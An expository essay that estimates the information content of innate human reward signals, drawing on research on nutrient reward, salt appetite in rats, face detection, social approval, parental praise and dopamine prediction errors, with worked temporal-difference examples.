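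Sugar can be rewarding even to an animal that cannot taste its sweetness. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues studied mice that lacked a protein needed for tasting sweetness (*Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling*, 2008). At first, the mice showed no preference for sugar water over plain water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water on one side of a cage and plain water on the other, in separate sessions. Afterwards, the mice preferred the side where they had drunk sugar, even when both bottles held plain water. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, did not have this effect. Drinking sugar also released dopamine in the mice's ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward.

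This means the body has a second food reward that depends on nutrients and does not require sweet taste. This reward conflicts with any claim that food must taste good to be rewarding, but not with the result for water, which has no calories to detect. The nutrient signal could correct the estimate from taste, for example when an animal learns that a bland root is filling.

The delay limits how much this signal can add to the count. A signal that builds up over minutes can't be traced to one forkful from a plate of several foods, so it is better counted by the meal than by the bite. Six meals and snacks a day, each graded to 2.6 bits, would provide at most 5,700 bits a year. The actual amount should be much lower for anyone who eats the same breakfast every morning.

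### A reward at every moment, with little news in it

Keramati and Gutkin's formula makes human reward dense, in the sense that there is a reward at every moment, because the body's internal state is always changing. Between drinks, a person loses water through her breath and skin, so her drive rises slightly and the reward is slightly negative. When she drinks, the reward becomes positive.

Such frequent feedback lets an animal learn to avoid danger before it dies, whereas a signal that only distinguished alive from dead would come too late. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. It didn't know which states were dangerous, but over a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point, because every step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment.

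A continuous signal can still carry few bits. If a person's water balance falls by about the same amount every second, each small punishment is predictable from the ones before it and adds almost no information. Suppose that ten bodily quantities affect reward, from temperature to the fullness of the bladder, and that in any ten minutes each has a one-in-ten chance of taking an unexpected step up or down. Together they would deliver 34 bits an hour, or about a hundredth of a bit a second. That is about 200,000 bits a year, or 16 million over a lifetime, counting only waking hours. Counting a new 2.6-bit reading of each quantity every second would instead give 44 billion bits over a lifetime, nearly 2,800 times as much.

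The inputs are invented. The lower total may still be too high, because the calculation assumes the ten quantities are independent. A fever raises body temperature, causes thirst and takes away appetite all at once, so counting these as three surprises would count one illness three times.

Animals also learn to counteract disturbances in advance. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop had disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves before the injection, which removed most of the disturbance and most of the feedback it provided.

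Keramati and Gutkin also describe drive as equivalent to "surprise", but a strong drive doesn't necessarily carry a lot of information. Their surprise measures how unlikely it is to find a member of the species in a given bodily state, whereas event information depends on what the individual expected. Few living people at any moment have gone a whole day without water, but a hiker who has done so expects to be thirsty, so her thirst carries little event information.

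The formula also implies that if future rewards count as much as present ones, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. So a person who nearly dies of thirst and then recovers gets the same total as one who stayed comfortable throughout. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by giving later rewards less weight, so that relief next week does not fully make up for suffering now.

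### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

A reward function that depends on the state of the body can change what an animal wants before it receives any new reward. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) showed this with 12 rats that had never been short of salt.

The researchers put a small tube into each rat's mouth so they could squirt in liquids it would not drink willingly. When one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat got a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was paired with neither liquid. The rat got the squirts regardless of what it did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing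 themselves against the far wall.

One night, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's response to a severe lack of salt. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

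The rats tasted the salt solution again only after this test, and now most of their reactions showed liking. They stuck out their tongues and licked their paws, as rats do for sugar. Several days later, once their salt levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, even though they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

Every experience the rats had had with the salt lever was bad, so they would have avoided it if they had relied on an average of past rewards. But they had learned that the lever meant a salty taste, and this knowledge, combined with hormones signalling a need for salt, made the lever attractive. Counting the rewards the rats had received would not capture this, because their behaviour changed before salt had ever tasted good to them.

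This result supports the optimists' case in one respect. A small inborn rule, roughly "salt is good when the body lacks it", redirected behaviour towards a lever, which no wild rat had encountered. The rule worked because the rat had already learned from its senses what the lever predicted. Most laboratory rats and most people today never run severely short of salt, so this rule adds nothing to their reward stream, just as a rule about a predator adds nothing if they never meet one.

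### How the lever became attractive

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, draw much the same distinction between learning systems that Seymour draws for pain. A model-free system stores only how good or bad things have been after a cue, while a model-based system stores what the cue predicts, in this case saltiness, and works out its value when needed. The experiment favours the model-based account, but it is unclear how the rats could value salt with no memory of it being pleasant, since they had only ever known strong salt as disgusting.

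In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes compares this result with experiments in which a change in an animal makes a familiar outcome better or worse for it. His explanation relies on the division between the learning and steering subsystems. As the rat tastes salt over its life, part of its brain learns which patterns of activity in the learning subsystem come just before a salty taste. When the lever later sets off the same patterns, the steering subsystem gets a signal that salt is on the way. An inborn circuit, which doesn't have to refer to levers, then marks this expectation as good if the body lacks salt.

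Byrnes has revised parts of this account, in one case because a rat rewarded for merely thinking about salt could sit and think about it all day. In the corrected version, the rat gets a positive signal when it starts to expect salt and a negative one if it gives up the idea, so it can't gain net reward without eating some.

Another possibility is that the rat can use its own reward circuitry to evaluate imagined outcomes. AlphaZero does something similar in chess, because it has the rules and can score any finished game it imagines. Byrnes doubts that a brain could do this, since its rewards depend on hormones, millions of sensory cells and the activity of entire brain regions. The objection seems weaker for this experiment. The rats' brains were already responding as if they were short of salt, so the rats had to imagine only the taste, not the state of their bodies.

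Dayan and Berridge also consider Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which a cue comes to activate some of the same brain areas as the thing it predicts. The lever would evoke a faint version of the salty taste, which the salt-hungry brain would find pleasant. More than 80% of the rats did show some liking reactions to the lever itself. But the substitution can't be complete, because a hungry rat that learns that another rat's arrival means food grooms the other rat and does not try to eat it.

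*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes mathematically how bodily state changes a cue's value. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the brain adds a term, log κ, to the cue's learned value. The term is zero (κ = 1) when the animal is in the bodily state in which it learned about the cue. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and a salt shortage raises log κ to 4, the lever's value becomes +2. Multiplying −2 by a positive number could not have made it positive. But adding 4 to every cue would have made the other levers more attractive too, so the model still works only if the rat knows which lever is associated with salt.

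The role of dopamine is also uncertain. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the lever and the salt shortage together raised activity in several reward areas, including the region that contains dopamine neurons. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons' response to the taste of salt depends on the body's salt balance. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main areas these neurons supply, did not reduce the animals' appetite for salt. Dopamine there may reflect the new value of salt without being needed for the animals to want it.

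The study used only twelve rats, but earlier experiments also support its main finding. In those experiments, rats short of salt drank a bitter or sour liquid that they had previously tasted mixed with salt, even though it no longer contained any and they had not tasted salt since the shortage began.

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that other studies found no such instant change. Rats that had learned to work for salt did not work harder when they became short of it until they had tasted it in that state. Robinson and Berridge think the results differ because their own rats had a distinctive cue in front of them, which could itself become attractive, while the others had to remember how good the result of an action had been. Cues that an animal has learned about only through other cues also tend to change more slowly.

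## Social approval and how innate circuits could detect it

When a senior scientist frowns at a mistake in a junior colleague's talk, the colleague may feel ashamed for the rest of the day. Sweet taste starts with receptors for sugar, but no receptor detects a colleague's respect. The brain learns what colleagues are years after birth, so inborn circuitry cannot contain the concept. If approval is an innate signal at all, something must connect the inborn circuit to concepts that each person learns.

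Asterisk treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example that hearing that Xiu finds you cute feels very different from hearing that Fang does, yet the brain stores the two facts in much the same form. The genome could not specify in advance which neurons will represent either person.

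Whether innate circuits can detect social approval could considerably change the lifetime count of reward information. Painful knocks are rare and most mouthfuls of food are predictable, but people react to each other for hours a day, often in ways that are hard to predict.

### Faces, voices and touch

An inborn circuit might respond to cues much simpler than approval. The best studied of these is the face. Newborns prefer to look at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth. *Face detection mechanisms* reports this preference within minutes of birth, and also in newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, newborns also prefer open eyes to closed ones, and a face looking at them to one looking away. They also prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, which they must have learned very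 quickly.

Psychologists disagree about why newborns prefer faces. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a theory in which an inborn detector, Conspec, responds to the rough geometry of a face and guides a separate system in the cortex, Conlearn, which learns to recognise faces. The alternative theory is that newborns have general visual preferences that faces happen to satisfy, such as a preference for patterns with more detail in the upper half. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* supports the inborn detector with evidence that infant monkeys raised without seeing faces still reacted more strongly to pictures of monkeys and human faces than to pictures of objects.

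The most likely site for such a detector is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded 605 neurons there, of which 216 responded to the images shown. These neurons responded fastest to face-like patterns of blobs. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, showed two adult macaques pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and human-made objects, matched for contrast, size and fineness of detail. Within 60 milliseconds, the activity of 222 neurons distinguished faces from the other pictures with 80% accuracy. The areas of the cortex that specialise in faces usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds.

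But when the researchers temporarily silenced the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, the responses almost disappeared. In adult monkeys, then, the face signal seems to reach the midbrain through the cortex rather than straight from the eye. This weakens the case for a face detector entirely separate from the parts of the brain that learn. The detector could still be inborn, because the signal may need only the earliest and simplest stage of the visual cortex. A model of that stage, built from simple edge filters, separated faces from other objects about as accurately as the neurons did.

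Detecting a face is also much easier than detecting approval. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, found one group of neurons that responds most strongly to threatening expressions and another that responds most strongly to fearful ones. A threatening face could signal disapproval, but neither group detects smiles.

The evidence for other cues is mixed. Newborns prefer their mother's voice, but they have heard it for months in the womb. Most babies start smiling at people at around six to eight weeks and laughing at three or four months. By then they have had many chances to learn that a smiling face comes with food and comfort. The evidence is stronger for gentle touch, because the skin contains nerve fibres that respond best to slow stroking, and skin contact with a parent calms a crying newborn.

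Even a clear inborn preference doesn't prove that a cue is rewarding. A newborn may look at a face only because a reflex turns its eyes that way.

### How a learned idea could trigger an inborn reaction

Byrnes proposes that the brain connects ideas to inborn reactions through small learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors. Each assessor receives signals from the learning subsystem and learns to predict what one circuit in the steering subsystem is about to do.

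Fear of spiders is a simple example. Suppose an inborn circuit makes a girl's heart race when it detects something small skittering across the floor. The assessor for a racing heart predicted 0 and the reaction was 1, so its error is +1. The error strengthens the assessor's connections from the neurons active at the time, including those that represent the spider. After several encounters, the spider neurons alone push the prediction close to 1. The prediction can then set off the reaction by itself, so the girl's heart races when someone tells her there is a spider behind her, even though the inborn circuit still has no concept of a spider.

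The assessor has to learn at the right moments. If the girl was daydreaming about a pop star when the spider appeared, the error might make her afraid of the pop star. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem prevents this by pulling her attention to the spider before the learning happens, and by turning the learning off while she is only imagining things.

Detecting approval takes another step, because the circuit must respond to someone else's feelings. In Byrnes's account, a face, voice or touch first switches on an innate flag that means roughly "thinking of another person". For a fraction of a second, the flag diverts the brain's attention from its own bodily feelings, so any idea of a feeling that is active in that moment is likely to be about the other person. If Zoe looks delighted, seeing her activates the idea of delight, and an assessor that learned to recognise the observer's own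 pleasure responds to Zoe's. When the flag and this assessor are active together, the steering subsystem has a usable sign that another person is pleased.

A further circuit turns the sign into reward, depending on whether Zoe is a friend or an enemy and how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her. Byrnes describes this circuit in diagrams, but a simplified version of the rule is:

r = F × A × P

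F runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. A is the jolt of arousal that Zoe causes, which reflects the stakes. P is how pleased she seems, and is negative if she seems displeased. A friendly boss with F = 0.5, A = 2 and P = 1 produces a reward of 1. A neighbour with the same F and P but A = 0.5 produces a reward of 0.25. If Zoe is an enemy, her pleasure is punishing and her displeasure is rewarding, which is how Byrnes explains spite.

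Byrnes argues that the circuit he proposes to explain compassion also makes people want approval, because it responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face them or says "hey". The other person is usually thinking about them at those moments, so the circuit mostly rewards being the cause of someone's pleasure. The role of arousal could explain why people care much more about some admirers than others. Byrnes mentions his nine-year-old, who constantly tries to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

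### Which parts have evidence

Byrnes is very confident about the inborn detectors and the learned predictors, and fairly confident about the roles of attention and simulated feelings. He considers the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Animal research provides evidence for some of the general machinery. Asterisk gives the example of young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons signal whether each note comes closer to the memorised version than expected, so a brain can evidently compute reward from something it has learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which supply separate compartments of the fly's learning centre, as one would expect if different predictors learned from different signals. Byrnes thinks that people have hundreds or thousands of these predictors.

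Nobody has found the flag, the friend-or-enemy signal or the circuit that combines them. Rats will free a trapped companion only if they are on friendly terms with it, which fits the theory. But Byrnes points out that a simpler mechanism could also explain why they help. Rats might make a particular squeak when they are happy, and other rats might find the squeak itself rewarding. If smiles and laughter work this way in people, they are much more like sweet taste, and the brain can reward them without simulating anyone's feelings.

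### Loneliness and reunion in mice

The clearest evidence that the hypothalamus produces social reward is about company rather than approval. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their siblings for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent in contact with its sibling when they met again. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

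The researchers found two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, the part of the hypothalamus where Byrnes guesses his flag might be. "Isolation neurons" were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when a companion arrived, while "reunion neurons" did the reverse. When the researchers activated the isolation neurons with light, mice that already had company sought more of it. Mice also avoided a chamber where light activated their isolation neurons and preferred one where it activated their reunion neurons. Reunion also released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. So the mouse brain seems to mark isolation as bad and company as good.

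The mice apparently detected company mainly through touch. Some lived behind a perforated divider that let them hear and smell their siblings, but when reunited they sought as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. Blind mice behaved much like sighted ones. After isolated mice ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, they sought less contact, whereas a bare tunnel made no difference. The researchers could examine only 15 isolation neurons during this test, but the cloth quietened more than 90% of them. Mice of another strain showed no preference for the cloth tunnel, so touch may matter less to them.

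A signal of this kind changes too slowly to deliver many bits. If company arrived or left unexpectedly five times a day, and the brain registered each time to the nearest minute, the signal would provide about 45 bits a day, or 16,000 a year, slightly less than the estimate for bumps in day care. Social reward can add much more only if the brain also responds to how people behave while they are present.

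### How often children get a reaction

Babies get many replies, but most of their sounds go unanswered. *The Origin of Protoconversation* measured this in all-day recordings of babies in their first three months. Caregivers replied to 10–21% of speech-like sounds and 13–17% of cries. The share is usually above 50% in laboratory studies, probably because researchers ask caregivers to interact with the baby.

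Babies studied in *The role of dyadic combinations of infants' behaviors* made an average of 16.3 sounds in six minutes of play, or 163 an hour. If caregivers answered 15% of these, a baby would get 24 replies an hour. Learning whether anyone answered would give the baby 0.61 bits per sound, or about 100 bits an hour. This estimate combines data from two different groups of babies, and few babies babble at that rate all day, so it is probably too high.

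Adult replies seem to influence the sounds babies make. *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* describes a feedback loop in which adults reply more often to speech-like sounds, and babies make more of these sounds after a reply. Babies might do this because they find replies rewarding, but a reply might also just prompt them to take another turn.

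Automatic counts of conversational turns provide little information about approval. The software used in *Couple Relationship Quality and the Infant Home Language Environment* counts a turn when a baby makes a sound within five seconds of an adult speaking, whether the adult said "clever girl," "put that down" or something about the weather.

The best-known figures for what parents say come from the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley. In the 1980s, they recorded 42 American families for an hour a month until the children were three. The rates below come from converting their counts into bits in the same way as for painful incidents, timed to the second, and adding the information about whether each remark was positive or negative.

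| Family | Encouragements an hour | Prohibitions an hour | Bits an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 32 | 5 | 320 |
| Working-class | 12 | 7 | 190 |
| On welfare | 5 | 11 | 160 |

The children of professionals heard more than six times as many encouragements as the children in families on welfare, but got only twice as much information, because prohibitions also carry information. At 12 waking hours a day, the rates come to 700,000 to 1.4 million bits a year, or 35 to 70 times the estimate for bumps in day care. These totals are likely too high. Parents may have talked more while an observer was there, and praise carries less information when a child can predict it, as when holding up a drawing.

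The sample was also small, with only six families on welfare. In 2019, Douglas Sperry and colleagues challenged Hart and Risley's most famous claim, that poorer children hear far fewer words. They found large differences among families of similar income, and a much smaller disadvantage for poorer children once they counted speech from other relatives and speech the children overheard. Critics replied that young children learn less from overheard speech. The dispute was about the number of words and did little to test the counts of encouragements and prohibitions.

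### Reactions to adults

Matthias Mehl and colleagues recorded samples of nearly 400 university students' daily conversations and estimated that each student spoke about 16,000 words a day. If we guess that a person says 16 words before someone else responds, that makes 1,000 turns a day, each followed by a reaction.

Suppose one turn in ten draws a smile, a laugh, a friendly touch or a warmer tone of voice. Each turn then carries 0.47 bits, and the total is 470 bits a day, or 14 million over 80 years. This figure covers only cues that inborn circuits might recognise unaided. It includes smiles and laughter, although the evidence that these circuits recognise them is thin.

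People can also recognise approval from a mark on an essay, an invitation or someone's choice of words. If they could use everything they have learned to classify each reaction as warm, neutral or cold, and all three were equally likely, each turn of conversation would carry 1.58 bits. Adding 100 messages, marks and online reactions a day would bring the lifetime total to 51 million bits.

| What counts as reward | Reactions a day | Bits per reaction | Bits a year | Bits in 80 years |
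|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn cues only | 1,000 | 0.47 | 170,000 | 14 million |
| Approval recognised through learned concepts too | 1,100 | 1.58 | 640,000 | 51 million |

Both totals assume that people cannot use the mood of a conversation to predict how others will take their next remark. They often can, so the real totals should be lower.

### Whether to count learned approval

Likes on social media are a fairly pure case of learned approval, because no inborn circuit could recognise one. Björn Lindström and colleagues analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people and found that their timing fitted models of reward learning. People tended to post again sooner when likes had been arriving faster. So a learned symbol can affect behaviour much as a reward would. Money can too, but few people would call it an innate reward.

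The stricter count excludes praise because it defines innate signals as unlearned, and a child has to learn Finnish before enjoying praise in Finnish. On this view, praise feels good because it has often come just before a smile, a hug or a treat, so counting both the praise and the hug would count the same reward twice.

Culture also determines much of what people approve of. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes argues against the common view that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for processing social rules, and proposes a cultural explanation instead. Even if Heyes is right about rules, approval itself could be an inborn reward. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have reinforced and punished behaviour since early in human history, and that this helped to pass on norms. That could happen whether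 people are born wanting approval or learn to want it as babies.

The case for the larger count depends on Byrnes's theory. If an assessor can trigger the inborn reaction by itself, a kind email produces the same sort of reward as a smile. The jingle would lose its appeal if ice cream stopped following it, but in Byrnes's account, an assessor does not learn while it is responding to someone else's feelings, so nothing corrects it if the kind email never leads to a smile. The pleasure of the email would then be additional reward, not just a forecast of later reward. One could test this by seeing whether praise loses its appeal when nothing else good ever follows it.

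Byrnes also thinks these reactions can occur when someone is alone, for example when they imagine a friend being impressed. Counting imagined approval could greatly increase the number of reward signals but would add much less information, because an imagined compliment depends mostly on what the person already believes about the friend.

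## Dopamine prediction errors: how much they carry and how much of it is new

The brain can produce much feedback without receiving any new reward, for example when a person imagines a compliment or hears an ice-cream van. Dopamine neurons respond to cues that predict a reward as well as to rewards themselves, and they briefly stop firing when an expected reward fails to arrive. If all these responses counted as reward, rewards would seem far more frequent than the counts of bumps, mouthfuls and smiles suggest. Whether they should count depends on what the brain calculates them from.

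### How a tone takes over from juice

The temporal-difference rule, a standard method in reinforcement learning, writes the prediction error as:

error = r_t + γV(s_t+1) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward at time t, V(s_t) is the learned value of the situation at that time, and V(s_t+1) is the learned value of the situation that follows. The constant γ (gamma) is usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. After each step, the learner corrects its estimate for the situation it has just left:

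new V(s_t) = old V(s_t) + α × error

The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the error that goes into the correction.

Suppose a thirsty monkey hears a tone, waits a second and then gets a sip of juice worth 1 unit. The tone always comes without warning, so the learned value just before it stays at zero. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the errors are:

| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the wait starts | Error when the juice arrives |
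|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Eventually | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

On trial 1 the juice is completely unexpected, so the error is 1 and the wait gains a value of 0.5. On trial 2 the start of the wait produces a positive error, because the wait now has value, and this error gives the tone some value too. By trial 10 nearly all of the response has moved to the tone. If the juice then failed to arrive, the error when it was due would be about −1.

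*Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal* (Bayer and Glimcher, 2005) describes earlier recordings that fit this pattern. When a stimulus was first paired with a reward, monkeys' dopamine neurons fired a burst after the reward. After many pairings, they fired after the stimulus and no longer responded to the reward.

### How closely the neurons follow the rule

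Bayer and Glimcher tested how precisely single neurons calculate prediction errors. Monkeys chose how long to wait before looking at a light. If they looked within a hidden time window, they got 0.2 to 0.28 millilitres of water, with more for later looks. The window moved without warning about every 100 trials, so the monkeys kept getting better or worse rewards than they were used to.

In 44 of the 50 neurons analysed, firing depended on the history of rewards. Across all the neurons, firing rose with the size of the latest reward and fell with the size of the previous six or seven, the most recent of which had the largest effect. The correction rule produces the same kind of weighted average. With α = 0.5, for example, the latest reward makes up half of the learned value, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth.

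A single neuron is still noisy. Reward history explained on average 29% of the variation in a neuron's firing (R² = 0.29). If both are normally distributed, the information one carries about the other is −½ log2(1 − R²), or about 0.25 bits per reward.

One reason for the low figure is that dopamine neurons fire slowly. Those in the experiment fired 5.3 pulses a second at rest and about 26 a second just after an unexpected reward. In the 150 milliseconds over which Bayer and Glimcher measured that burst, a neuron would fire roughly one pulse at rest and four after the reward, so its signal can have only a few distinguishable levels.

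Negative prediction errors are even harder to signal, because dopamine neurons fire so rarely that their rate has little room to fall. Firing fell to zero whenever a reward was clearly worse than recent ones, whether the shortfall was moderate or large. Bayer and Glimcher suggest that a separate system may carry the negative errors.

Combining neurons gives a clearer signal. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained two monkeys to bid for juice. On each trial, a picture showed which of three amounts was on offer, and the monkey used a lever to bid some of its 1.2 millilitres of water against a random bid from a computer. If the monkey's bid was at least as high as the computer's, it got the juice and gave up the amount of water the computer had bid. Its best strategy was to bid exactly what the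 juice was worth to it, since a higher bid risked giving up water worth more than the juice, and a lower one risked missing juice worth more than the water.

The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and the dopamine response to the picture varied with the bids. When a monkey made nearly equal bids for different amounts, the responses were also about equal. So the responses reflected what the juice was worth to the monkey at that moment, rather than its volume.

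A program that estimated the coming bid from the neurons' firing, called a decoder, did poorly with one neuron. With about 20 neurons chosen at random from those sensitive to bids, it explained about 60% of the variation in the bids. In the preprint of the same study, Hill and colleagues report that 10 to 20 neurons were enough when they added the best ones first. By the formula above, 60% is 0.66 bits about each bid. The true figure may be higher, partly because the researchers recorded the neurons over several weeks rather than all at once.

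Some dopamine neurons also follow values that change gradually. In *Tonic firing mode of midbrain dopamine neurons continuously tracks reward values* (Wang, Toyoshima and colleagues, 2021), monkeys watched a bar whose green part grew or shrank to indicate how much liquid they would get. Of 99 neurons, 19 fired faster and faster as the green part grew, 15 fired more and more slowly as it shrank, and few did both.

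The green part stopped changing at a random moment within 2.45 seconds. Firing generally dipped when the green part stopped growing and jumped when it stopped shrinking, as one would expect if the monkeys had been hoping for more growth or fearing more shrinkage.

This continuous signal carries less information than it appears to, because the green part changed at a constant speed and the main thing a monkey could not predict was when it would stop. If it was equally likely to stop in any tenth of a second, the stopping time carried about 4.6 bits. The monkey got those bits by watching the screen, before any liquid arrived.

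### One number or many

A person has about 300,000 dopamine neurons, according to *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019). If all these neurons signal the same number, having so many adds little information, because the extra neurons only help to average out noise.

If each neuron were as informative as the average one in Bayer and Glimcher's experiment and had independent noise, 20 neurons would convey about 1.6 bits about the error, and all 300,000 would convey about 8.5 bits. In a large group, doubling the number of neurons would add only half a bit. Real neurons probably convey less, because they share inputs and therefore some noise. Hill and colleagues' decoder got only 0.66 bits from 20 neurons, although the task was different.

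Two bits, or four distinguishable levels, therefore seems a reasonable allowance for one shared number. If the brain sends a new number three times a second, the capacity is 6 bits a second. That is the same order of magnitude as the online commenter's guess of 3.

The capacity is much larger if different neurons send different messages. Stalnaker and colleagues point out that even 20 or 30 separate dimensions could produce up to a billion patterns, equivalent to 30 yes-or-no signals, or 30 bits. They also consider a figure of 1,000 bits for part of the rat's midbrain, after assuming that many neurons duplicate each other.

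| What the neurons send | Bits per update | Bits a second | Bits in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared number with four levels | 2 | 6 | 10 billion |
| 30 independent yes-or-no signals | 30 | 90 | 150 billion |
| 1,000 independent yes-or-no signals | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 trillion |
| A separate yes-or-no signal from every neuron | 300,000 | 900,000 | 1,500 trillion |

(All rows assume three updates a second and 16 waking hours a day.)

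The bottom row is certainly too high, because many dopamine neurons respond to the same events. All the figures are channel capacities. Even the lowest is about 200 times the estimate for a lifetime of approval, which is the largest estimate so far of what people actually receive.

### What the differences between neurons convey

Stalnaker and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons can signal what was surprising about a reward as well as how good it was. They trained rats to collect drops of grape or tropical-punch drink and then swapped the flavours without warning. The neurons fired more after a swap, even though the rats liked both flavours equally.

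The pattern of activity across 30 neurons distinguished the two flavours within about 175 milliseconds of the drop arriving, though no single neuron did. The pattern faded as the rats got used to the new flavour, so it seems to have reflected surprise rather than taste. The researchers had to combine recordings from seven rats to get the 30 neurons, so they never observed the full pattern in one brain.

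Scans of 23 people who had learned which pictures came before sweet or savoury food smells showed something similar. When the smell unexpectedly changed, midbrain activity could be used to identify the new one with about 63–64% accuracy. If the choice was between two equally likely smells, this amounts to only 0.05 bits per surprise. A scan combines the signals of thousands of neurons, so the neurons themselves may carry much more information, but the experiment falls far short of demonstrating a billion patterns.

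*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews this and related research in rats and people, and concludes that dopamine carries much richer information than value alone. That would make it more useful for learning which events lead to which. But the rat's tongue had already detected the grape flavour, so a dopamine signal about flavour mostly passes on sensory information.

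Neurons can also differ in the standard they compare rewards with. In distributional coding, each neuron raises its standard after a reward above it and lowers it after a reward below it. If the upward steps are three times as large as the downward steps, the standard settles where three-quarters of rewards fall below it. If the downward steps are three times as large, it settles where only a quarter do. Together, neurons with different standards represent the range of likely rewards rather than just the average.

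*Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward* (Schütt, Kim and Ma, 2024) compared recordings from mice with an efficient code, one that conveys as much information as possible with a limited number of pulses. The rewards were seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, some more common than others. The midpoints of 39 neurons' responses were spread across the range of rewards much as they would be in the efficient code. In simulations, populations of varied neurons conveyed clearly more information than the best population of identical ones.

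This kind of variety makes one number more precise, but that number still measures how much reward came. Given how often each amount occurred, the size of each reward carried about 2.6 bits on average, so no arrangement of neurons could have conveyed more than that about the amount.

The firing of other neurons may reflect what the animal is doing. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings from 52 neurons in mice that had learned to expect a reward after a tone. The firing of 16 neurons reflected the reward, 9 the tone, 17 licking and 8 other movements. Some neurons reflected several of these, and 20 reflected none.

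The signals also differed between parts of the striatum, the main area that dopamine neurons supply. Dopamine fibres in the outer parts responded strongly to a reward the mice fully expected, although the temporal-difference rule gives an error of zero for such a reward. Fibres in the inner parts hardly responded. In a simulation based on the recordings, neurons supplying the inner parts estimated value more accurately than a mixture of all the neurons did, while those supplying the outer parts consistently underestimated rewards. Avvisati and colleagues suggest that each part receives a signal suited to its function.

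A nutrient pathway is more relevant to innate reward. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) reports that specialised neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, which helps link flavours with nutrients. If the brain computes separate errors for food, water, pain and company, r_t is a list of numbers, and each can be surprising on its own. This would not raise the earlier estimates, because they already count those channels separately.

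Most of the recordings used food or drink as the reward. Hill and colleagues point out that we don't yet know whether dopamine neurons encode the value of social events in the same way, so applying these figures to a smile or a compliment is a guess.

### What the error adds to the reward

A prediction error can be large and frequent and still contain very little new information about reward. This follows from the temporal-difference rule. Suppose an observer knows all of the brain's learned values and can see each situation as it occurs. The observer can work out γV(s_t+1) − V(s_t), which leaves r_t as the only unknown part of the error. Adding a known number to an uncertain one does not change how uncertain it is, so:

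H(error | V, s_t, s_t+1) = H(r_t | V, s_t, s_t+1)

H is the entropy in bits, and everything after the bar is already known. The error contains exactly the information in the reward, beyond what the brain has learned and can sense.

A chess program that learns by this rule and makes 40 moves in a game gets 40 errors, because its learned value changes after every move. But the reward arrives only at the end, as a win, a loss or a draw, so it can carry at most 1.58 bits. With γ = 1, the 40 errors add up to the final result minus the value of the opening position.

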